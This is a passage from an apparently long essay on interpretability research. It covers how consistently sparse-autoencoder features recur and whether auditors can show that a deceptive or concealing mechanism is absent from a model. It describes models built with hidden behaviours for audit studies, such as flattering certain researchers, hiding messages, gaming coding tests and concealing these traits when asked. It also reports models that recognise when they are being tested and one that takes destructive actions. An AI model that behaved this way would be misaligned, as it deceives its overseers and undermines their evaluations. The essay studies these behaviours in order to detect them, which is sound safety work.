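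In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupied a narrower region than the stable ones, and the region was similar across SAEs. Some overlap would occur by chance, because the region is large, with an effective size of about 60 percent of the available dimensions. Better evidence of a shared region comes from a program trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE by their directions, which did almost as well on another SAE. The researchers accept that this does not prove that every unstable feature arises the same way.

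This changes what researchers should count as a part. If they define each type by a single direction, many proposed types will not recur, but a type defined by the region that several directions share may recur. The fly researchers made a similar choice when they merged cell types whose boundaries differed from brain to brain.

### Attempts to make features recur

Training SAEs on more data makes their features more consistent, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of activity from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activity nearly as well as this reference, but only 2 percent of its features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct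 the same activity almost equally well with mostly different features. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features will converge as data increases, but only if all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features. Where several sets of features are equally good, as in the crowded plane, more data will not determine which set an SAE learns. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8 percent of features remained unstable even after 10 billion tokens.

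Another approach is to change the training objective. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × the sum of all squared encoder and decoder weights

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, the share of live features that recurred across three seeds, by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But the penalty also killed about 90 percent of the features, leaving 1,699 out of 16,384 in one SAE. In absolute numbers, that is a rise from at most about 330 shared features to about 600.

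Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether adding a feature's direction to the model's activity would push its text towards the feature's supposed meaning. The success rate rose from 6.3 to 13.0 percent with the penalised SAE. This excludes 115 of the 300 features sampled from that SAE, because they had no valid description to test. Counting them all as failures would lower the rate to 8 percent. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, so an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might provide much of it too.

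Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency between runs, and report a score of 0.80 for one kind of SAE with well-chosen settings. The score is the average similarity of matched features, so it can't be compared directly with the share of features that pass a threshold. Greater stability isn't always an improvement, because an SAE could learn the same features in every run by learning only the most obvious ones. A researcher who raises stability should therefore check what the SAE has lost.

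### Predictions beyond the definition

Two features with the same direction need not do the same thing, because they may be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two models that process images. He paired the features of two SAEs by direction, removed one feature from the model's activity, and separately removed its match. He then compared the resulting changes in the model's output:

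error = (squared distance between the two changes) ÷ (squared size of the first change)

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, meaning the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. In three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, between 12 and 70 percent of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, or when he used an SAE whose directions had stayed random. Matching by direction therefore predicts a shared effect, but the pass rate varies so much that researchers have to repeat the test for each model and layer.

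Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used activity to rule out misleading matches. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary recurred more reliably than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. A feature in a crowded region might match a nearby direction instead of its true counterpart, which is the same worry as with a layer of similar heads. But matched features were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. The matching rule used only directions, so this agreement in activity is independent evidence that the features correspond.

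Lim and colleagues could also use measurements of a single SAE to predict which features would recur, which would spare researchers from training several. Given one stable and one unstable feature from Pythia-70M, their program ranked the stable one higher about 87 percent of the time. It did nearly as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it did worse than chance until they rescaled the measurements to suit that model, after which it was right 77 percent of the time.

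### Do two models share an interpretation?

All of these tests compare individual parts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test of whether two whole models carry out a task by the same algorithm, even if nobody knows what the algorithm is. Sun and Toneva call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list every such model, so they sample some by finding the parts that a model does not need for the task and altering them. The altered models should still use the same algorithm.

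Their program compares the internal activity of a model with that of one of its own variants and with that of the other model. It measures how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activity into the other. Each round makes two such comparisons, one starting from each model:

score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of comparisons in which a model's own variant was closer. If the two models use the same algorithm, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If it is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0. With 100 rounds, a variant that was closer in 180 of the 200 comparisons would give 0.2. As with the fly rule, the difference between two models counts only if it exceeds the variation within each.

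Sun and Toneva first tested the score on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers for each. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, but pairs that matched a sorting algorithm with a counting one averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

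Sun and Toneva then studied indirect-object identification, which Xu also studied. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, but 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This fits the earlier findings, but the families also differ in their training text and in other ways, which could make their activity differ even if they used the same algorithm. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

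The method is promising for extending an explanation of a small model to a larger one, because it doesn't require anyone to explain the larger one first. However, someone must already have found the circuit in both models to determine which parts the program can safely alter. A mistake in identifying the circuit would produce variants that no longer use the original algorithm. The score also applies to only one task at a time, so it could not establish that two heads belong to the same type in general.

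### A mechanism found in only one model

One could object that recurrence is the wrong test, because a mechanism in a deployed model can affect its users whether or not it would appear in another run. Trott discusses a version of this objection, that interpretability is the study of individual cases and doesn't need to generalise. He replies that most researchers in the field want general claims, and that their work will be much harder without them. He quotes a 2020 article by Olah and colleagues, who wrote that if mechanisms were not shared between models, researchers would have to "focus on a handful of models of particular societal importance" and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

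That reply explains why researchers would like mechanisms to recur, but it doesn't show that a mechanism which doesn't recur is unreal. If ablating a head repeatedly ruins a model's performance on a task, the head matters in that model. Some training runs may fail to learn what others do. In one analysis of copying, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) includes only the seeds whose models had learned to copy. The failure of other seeds would not make the copying heads in the successful models less real. A head peculiar to one base model can also become widespread, because every model fine-tuned from that base inherits it.

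The objection therefore holds for claims about a part but not for claims about a type. A researcher who finds a mechanism in one model can say what it does there, but has no grounds for expecting it elsewhere. The objection also doesn't cover SAE features that disappear when someone trains a second SAE on the same model, because the model hasn't changed and the difference must come from the SAEs. Such a feature may still correspond to something real, but the researcher needs other evidence, such as an ablation or a match in activity.

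Researchers with only one model can still check whether the same parts matter across different inputs. In most of the models in the copying analysis, the 16 heads that mattered most for one example overlapped with those for another far more than random sets would. Researchers can also ablate a part in several ways, or ask another team to find the mechanism without telling them where to look. These checks guard against mistaking a quirk of the method for a mechanism in the model, an error that a second training run would also help catch.

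## Using types to argue that a dangerous mechanism is absent

A researcher can show that a mechanism exists by finding one example and ablating it. To show that a model does not contain a mechanism, the researcher has to search for it and find nothing, but a search can miss a mechanism that is there. The researcher may have searched an incomplete list of parts, or used a definition that excludes the form the mechanism takes in that model.

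### Listing every feature

Researchers call the most ambitious version of this search enumerative safety. They would list every feature of a model, check each one, and conclude that the model cannot do certain harmful things because nothing in it could produce them. A group at Anthropic proposed the idea in 2022 in work on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Chris Olah, a member of the group, returned to the idea in an informal essay, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023).

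Developers would like to say that a model will never lie to its users or manipulate them. Ordinary testing can't establish this, because it estimates a model's average behavior on inputs like those in the test. The worst input may be unlike any of them, and nobody can try every input. But a model has a finite number of features, so Olah suggests that a complete set "might give one a hook to enumerate over". He calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and thinks there is a significant chance that it won't work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly hopes that looking inside a model might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Developers now learn of a jailbreak only when someone finds one that works.

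A list of features would not be enough by itself. A model that can follow the plot of a spy novel has to represent deception, so a deception feature is not evidence that the model deceives anyone. The developer needs to show that the feature is active when the model reads about a lie but does not affect what the model tells its users. That is a claim about circuits, and supporting it requires knowing what each feature affects as well as what it represents.

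### The premises of an absence claim

Imagine that a developer claims that a model contains no circuit for hiding dangerous abilities from its evaluators. As evidence, the developer trains an SAE on the model, has a program label every feature, and reports that no feature labelled as concealment affects the model's answers. The conclusion follows only if four premises are true:

1. Features are the right units to examine.
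2. The list of features is complete.
3. The type "concealment" covers every form the danger could take.
4. The labelling program recognises concealment when it examines an example.

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* disputes the choice of units. It argues that a plan to check every feature depends on a strong version of the view that networks are built from features. The essay says weaker versions are probably true, but the strong one probably isn't. Olah describes how easily a search can settle on the wrong unit. Researchers often look for a concept by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activity. In an image model, the layers just before the one that detects dog heads detect snouts, fur and eyes. A probe can combine these into an accurate dog detector, although nothing in those layers represents a dog's head. An auditor could similarly report a "deception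 feature" when the model has only the ingredients of one.

Anthropic recently searched for every case in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, but the set of transcripts it searched was incomplete. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in another set of transcripts of tests with internet access, which the search had missed. Anthropic was searching records of behaviour, not the inside of a model, but an auditor who checks every entry in an incomplete dictionary can likewise miss a dangerous mechanism that the dictionary leaves out.

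The type can also be too narrow. A reader's comment on Neel Nanda's essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) points out that an AI system might restrict people's freedom for what it took to be their own good, or harm them as a side effect of trying hard to do a task. A search for hostile intentions would find none in either case.

If the four premises were independent and a developer were 90 percent sure of each, the chance that all four hold would be only 66 percent. If one were false, the model might still be safe, but the search would no longer be good evidence that it is.

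### What each rule leaves open

A functional type is the natural choice for an absence claim, because people care about what a model does. But a part can do different things on different inputs, so a claim that no part conceals information has to hold for every input. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden behaviours, some of which appear only in specific circumstances. One model gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and behaves normally with everyone else. Another hides messages about AI welfare, but only when the context indicates that it is generating training data. An auditor who ablated the responsible parts during ordinary conversations would see no relevant change.

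More testing gives only limited assurance. If an auditor tries n randomly chosen inputs and never sees the behaviour, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 such tests, the behaviour could still occur in as many as 300 of every million conversations. This limit holds only if users send the same mix of inputs as the auditor did, and someone who knows the trigger won't do that. Self-repair can also hide a part's role, even on the tested inputs.

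Statistical types do not require an auditor to choose a task. The auditor can measure every attention head in the same way and report that none resembles a known concealment circuit, a modest claim that another team could check. But different models can perform the same task with different circuits, and a circuit that conceals information in an unfamiliar way may not resemble the known examples. Repeated testing could make this problem worse. If a developer retrains a model until the test finds nothing, the final model may be free of concealment or may conceal information in a way the test cannot detect.

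A developer who uses a developmental type argues from the training record. If a mechanism forms only when training rewards a certain behaviour, and training never rewarded that behaviour, the mechanism should be absent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this general kind, claiming that the processes used to train the models it covers were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced a pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. (A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend.) Outside auditors can seldom check such a claim because they rarely have the training record.

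Even with a full record, ruling out one way a model could have learned to conceal things does not rule out the others. It might have learned by imitating stories about spies, by earning rewards for passing tests it should have failed, or through fine-tuning by a customer. And, as the experiment with nested parentheses showed, the training data does not determine which method a model learns.

A model may also keep developing after the audit. Another reader asked Nanda about models that keep learning while in use. He replied that he would expect interpretations to fail only if this learning took a sizeable fraction of the original training compute, and that researchers could then retrain their tools. Researchers who claim that a mechanism is absent should therefore name the checkpoint they examined.

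### How much a clean result is worth

Probability theory can tell us how much an unsuccessful search should reassure us. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model contains the dangerous mechanism, and let s be the share of real cases that the detector finds. If the detector never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result

remaining risk = p(1 − s) ÷ (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If 100 of 1,000 models contain the mechanism, each model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before the search. A detector that finds 90 percent of cases flags 90 models and passes the other 910, including 10 dangerous ones. A model that passes therefore has a 1.1 percent chance of being dangerous. If the mechanism takes an unfamiliar form and the detector finds only 30 percent of such cases, it passes 970 models, including 70 dangerous ones. The remaining risk is then 7.2 percent, not much lower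 than the original 10 percent.

Auditors do not know which of these situations they are in. They measure a detector on examples they already have, so the 90 percent applies to familiar forms. If half of the 100 dangerous models are familiar and half are not, the detector misses 5 of the 50 familiar models and 35 of the 50 unfamiliar ones. The remaining risk is then 40 in 940, or 4.3 percent, and seven eighths of it comes from forms on which the detector is untested. Running the same detector again would do little to reduce that part of the risk.

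The reported detection rate also depends on how the auditor defines the type. On these 100 dangerous models, the detector finds 90 percent of "circuits like the ones we know" but 60 percent of "circuits that conceal information". An auditor could therefore raise the rate from 60 to 90 percent by narrowing the definition, without finding any more cases. Auditors should report the definition and the list of test cases along with the detection rate.

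The table shows how the remaining risk depends on the probability before the search, which nobody can measure and on which experts disagree widely.

| Probability before the search | Detector finds 90% | Detector finds 60% | Detector finds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 4.3% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 28.6% | 41.2% |

If a good detector found no dangerous mechanism, that would reassure most people who were already fairly confident there wasn't one, but it would not persuade someone who thought there was an even chance of one and suspected it would take a new form.

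### What dictionaries leave out

An SAE only approximates a model's activity, so the full equation has a remainder:

h = Dz + e

where e is everything in the activity that the dictionary's features do not reproduce. An auditor who checks every feature has not checked e. A small average error offers limited comfort, because a mechanism that is active on one token in a million hardly affects the average. All of it could be in the remainder.

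Rare features are the most likely to be missing. If a feature is active on a fraction f of tokens, the chance that it never appears in n training tokens is about exp(−fn). Ghosh and colleagues trained their reference SAE for Gemma 2 2B on 500 million tokens. A feature that is active once in a billion tokens has a 61 percent chance of never appearing in a sample of that size. Even if the feature appears a few times, the SAE may still leave it out, because it has a limited number of entries and training favours features that reduce the error more often. A secret trigger phrase is an extreme case, because its designer would choose a phrase that nobody else uses.

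Ecologists can estimate how much a search has missed by catching fish in a lake, marking and releasing them, then catching another sample. If 42 percent of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 42 percent of the fish. Paulo and Belrose's two Pythia dictionaries also shared 42 percent of their features. Each dictionary has 32,768 features, which suggests a total of about 78,000 (32,768 ÷ 0.42), of which each contains fewer than half.

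That figure is crude. The method assumes that all features are equally easy to find, but rare ones are harder to find, so the true total could be much higher. It could also be lower, since some entries are only fragments or combinations of others. Paulo and Belrose's comparison of nine dictionaries is better evidence. Each dictionary still contained many features that the other eight lacked, so there was no sign that the list was close to complete.

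A complete list of directions might still omit information. In the discussion of Nanda's essay, one commenter warned that SAE reconstructions could "smuggle in" a great deal through the exact strengths of the features, or through features that don't quite mean what their labels suggest. For example, a feature labelled "French" could be slightly stronger when the writer is a child, and a later layer could use the difference. Another commenter thought that existing explanations account for only about 20 to 50 percent of the small parts of models they are meant to explain.

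A further comment suggests that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. They would then need to check whether the model was still useful, but not whether the discarded part was dangerous. This is a sensible aim, but today's dictionaries are far from capturing 99.9 percent of a model.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

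To measure how well a detector works, researchers need models in which they know what there is to find, so they usually plant a behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 audit in which four teams of people searched a model for a hidden objective that its makers had trained into it. Three teams found it. Human audits are hard to repeat because the auditors cannot forget the answer and try again with different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent instead, which let them run thousands of audits.

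The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. These included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in some copies by training on conversations that demonstrated it, and in others by training on made-up documents that described it. The models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method trained the model to imitate answers that gave nothing away. The other also showed it the confessions as examples of what to avoid. This produced four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total.

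The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a second program judged whether any was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the model being audited. The most successful of these had the hidden-behaviour model continue pieces of raw text, and raised the rate to 58.0 percent. Tools that used the model's internal activity raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained with documents and simple imitation, but lowered it by three or four points on models that had also learned from examples of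 what to avoid. One tool, which altered the model's activity to make it more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the altered models reported faults they did not have.

The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. If these were detection rates in the formula above, a clean audit would lower a 10 percent prior to 5.1 percent for the easiest group and 8.0 percent for the hardest. These estimates are still generous because the auditor knew that there was a behaviour to find and had ten guesses. The experiment also could not show how often the auditor would report a behaviour in a model that had none, since every model had a planted one.

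Two of the failures correspond to premises of an absence claim, namely that the relevant features would be on the auditor's list and that the auditor would recognise them. No internal tool helped the auditor discover that one model praised Anthropic's researchers. Several of these tools recorded the model's activity on 50 generic prompts. Those prompts may never have triggered the behaviour, in which case the relevant features would not have been on the list. The auditor usually succeeded when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. An SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems. The auditor saw these features but did not recognise them as evidence, asked general coding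 questions and missed the cheating.

Looking inside models may still be useful. With one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, an SAE raised the auditor's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect that more capable agents may use the tools better, and the auditor here was far from the most capable model available in late 2026. But they warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activity.

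The method researchers use to plant a behaviour can distort the results in other ways too. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 small models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had reduced the models' chat quality to 86 percent of the unaltered model's and made their written reasoning easy to tell apart from that model's. The researchers planted the same rules again with a gentler method that compares good answers with bad ones, then tested nine interpretability tools on both versions. One tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which words the model ranks highest at that point. It recovered the rule better in the models whose knowledge and chat quality had improved most.

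Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models with harmless quirks, where the logit lens's success had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's score on a test of general knowledge. So damage from planting can make a tool look worse than it would be on a real model, while the traces left by narrow fine-tuning can make it look better. To make planted models more lifelike, the researchers average the weights of the altered model with those of the original:

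new weights = (1 − q) × original + q × altered

The planted behaviour is at full strength when q is 1 and gone when q is 0. Intermediate values keep some of the behaviour while restoring much of the original model's ability. Auditors could use the same method to measure how their detection rate falls as the planted behaviour weakens, which would be more informative than a single rate for the strongest version.

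### How Anthropic uses internal evidence

A system card reports how a developer tested a new model. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic uses internal evidence mostly to explain or qualify behavior it has observed. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview has a long section analyzing the model's internal activity, including during training. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, these analyses found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was misbehaving. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicates it is "aware that these actions are transgressive". These findings all claim that something is present, and internal evidence supports that kind of claim best.

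Anthropic also studies its models' internal activity to learn whether they can tell when they are being tested. It reported that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguishes tests from real use, though Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, according to the card, 43 percent of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

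This finding weakens the behavioural evidence, but it is hard to say by how much. A model that detects a test undermines the result only if it then behaves better than usual. Cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so readers cannot tell how far to adjust their confidence in the clean results.

In its August risk report, Anthropic comes closest to claiming that a dangerous mechanism is absent. It writes that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and supports this with four narrower claims.

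| Evidence | How likely Anthropic considers the misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour | Somewhat unlikely |
| The processes that trained these particular models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The assessment of these models' alignment | Unlikely |

Interpretability can contribute to the four but is not one of them. In an earlier risk assessment, Anthropic listed "exploratory" interpretability as one of at least six kinds of evidence that a model could not have undermined its own evaluation. The others included tests for hidden messages and exercises with planted behaviours.

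These four reasons to think misalignment unlikely are probably not independent. If they were, they would together make it very unlikely. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the assessments of those models would have revealed a problem. If the assessments all miss the same kind of problem, the reasons in the first and last rows of the table both fail.

Anthropic does not conclude that its models contain no deceptive circuit. The report acknowledges that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that they may recognise tests more often, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm from any misalignment, so its case does not depend entirely on showing that misalignment is absent. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low"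 to "low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 because it had become less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, kept the estimate at "low". This caution is justified because planted behaviours often escape detection.

### Harmless parts in dangerous combinations

Nanda's essay explains why he no longer believes that interpretability is the only realistic path to reliable safeguards. He thinks that "rigorously proving the absence of deception circuits seems incredibly hard", because an auditor could always have missed one, and nobody can say whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of a model would be enough. He also doubts that probes would be reliable enough. When a reader mentioned a deception probe that was 95 to 99 percent accurate, he replied that he would be shocked if probes exceeded 99 percent confidence on new generations of models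 and unfamiliar inputs.

Even a complete and correctly labelled list of parts might not show that a dangerous mechanism is absent. One participant in the discussion was unsure what could emerge from "combining many things that individually make sense". For example, a model might have one circuit that works out what a user is worried about, another that adapts the model's tone to the user, and a third that recommends products. All three are useful, and an auditor who examined them separately would pass them. Together they could lead the model to press frightened people to buy things they don't need.

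Checking combinations quickly becomes impractical. A model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three, and a circuit may involve dozens of parts. Most combinations do nothing of interest, but the auditor has to know which ones they can ignore.

Olah's answer to the problem of numbers is to look for structure above the level of single features. A large database is understandable because its entries are organised, and he hopes the same is true of features. Some seem to form families. For example, certain language models appear to have neurons for a given word in a given language, so two variables, the word and the language, describe the whole family. He also compares circuits to small veins and asks whether networks have anything like a heart or a respiratory system. If they do, an auditor could examine a manageable number of large structures and the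 connections between them. The circuits that together exploit frightened customers might then appear as a single system.

So far this is mainly a hope. Most of Olah's examples come from image models, because superposition has made it harder to find similar structure in language models. Treating a thousand features as one type also ignores the differences between them, and the dangerous feature might be the exception. A family is a good guide to where to look, but the members that fit it badly still need to be checked individually.

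AI systems could do much of the checking instead, and could look through millions of features without tiring. Olah takes this possibility seriously but asks whether we should trust an AI to audit another AI. He worries that many ways of addressing this trust problem would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

Others respond to the critics by no longer demanding proof. Nanda himself favours combining several imperfect defences, one of which is internal evidence. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he described how his team gave up the goal of understanding models completely in favour of methods that researchers can test on practical safety tasks. According to the summary of his 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, the new standard is to pick up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time, provided that other techniques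 fill in the gaps.

The two 90s in that standard have different consequences. If a tool can read a concept but misses it one time in ten, and the misses are independent, it has a one in a thousand chance of missing the concept three times in a row. But it will always miss a concept in the tenth it cannot read, however often the model uses it. Watching a model for longer therefore makes up for unreliable readings but not for an incomplete dictionary. The standard is much better suited to monitoring, where catching most problems is worthwhile, than to showing that a mechanism is absent.

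Adding a second kind of evidence helps only if it finds cases that the first kind misses. Suppose behavioural tests find 70 percent of dangerous models. If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 10 percent, a clean result lowers it to 3.2 percent. If an internal method finds 50 percent of dangerous models, and its misses are unrelated to those of the tests, two clean results lower the probability to 1.6 percent. If the internal method finds only models that the tests also find, the probability stays at 3.2 percent.

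The audits by Sheshadri and colleagues show that methods with similar overall scores can succeed on different models. One of their tools gave the auditor summaries from Petri, a program that tests models in many simulated conversations. The auditor succeeded in 30.9 percent of runs with this tool, slightly less often than with chat alone. But it identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 with chat alone. For models that secretly put animal welfare first, it succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat alone. Both methods are behavioural, so the comparison doesn't show that internal evidence adds anything new, but the same analysis could show whether it does if it included an internal method. Auditors should report which cases each method finds, since an overall rate doesn't show how much the methods overlap.

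### Clearing a part only if no rule flags it

The three rules of membership miss different things, so a cautious auditor could use them together. A part would pass only if ablating it does not affect the dangerous behaviour, it does not resemble known dangerous parts, and its history contains nothing suspicious. If each rule misses 30 percent of dangerous parts, and their misses are independent, only 2.7 percent of dangerous parts would pass all three.

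The misses are probably related, because researchers would develop all three tests on the same known examples, and a new kind of mechanism could escape them all. If 10 percent of dangerous parts are invisible to all three tests, and each test independently misses another 20 percent, then each test misses 30 percent on its own. Together they miss about 11 percent, which is four times as many as if the misses were unrelated but still far fewer than any single test misses.

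The drawback is more false alarms. If each rule wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless parts, again independently, at least one rule will flag about 3 percent of them. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is about 30, which a small team could examine by hand. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, it is about 3,900, which would take nearly 1,000 hours to review at 15 minutes each. A large company could afford this for an important model, especially if AI agents did the first review.

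But with that many false alarms, the rules alone would almost never clear a whole model, even if all 1,024 heads were harmless. Someone has to review the flagged parts and decide which to dismiss, so the reviewer's errors matter too. If the rules flag 89 percent of dangerous parts and the reviewer recognises 90 percent of those, the two steps together catch 80 percent. For a model with a 10 percent chance of containing one dangerous part, a clean result would leave a risk of about 2.2 percent. The risk could be higher, because a reviewer who has dismissed 3,000 harmless features in a row may recognise fewer than 90 percent of the dangerous ones.

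The procedure has to leave a part uncleared if any test is missing. Otherwise a developer could pass the developmental test by not keeping checkpoints, since a part with no recorded history would show nothing suspicious. Under this rule, outside auditors of most commercial models could not clear any part. They could still report which tests each part had passed, but anyone relying on that report would have to trust the developer about the tests the auditors could not run.

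These checks also apply to parts one at a time, so all three circuits in the model that exploits frightened customers would pass. An auditor could catch such a combination only by applying the same rules to whole circuits, which no one has fully listed, or by testing the model's behaviour directly. The procedure is therefore most useful for deciding which parts to study more closely. It reduces the chance of overlooking a dangerous part whose form someone has already imagined.
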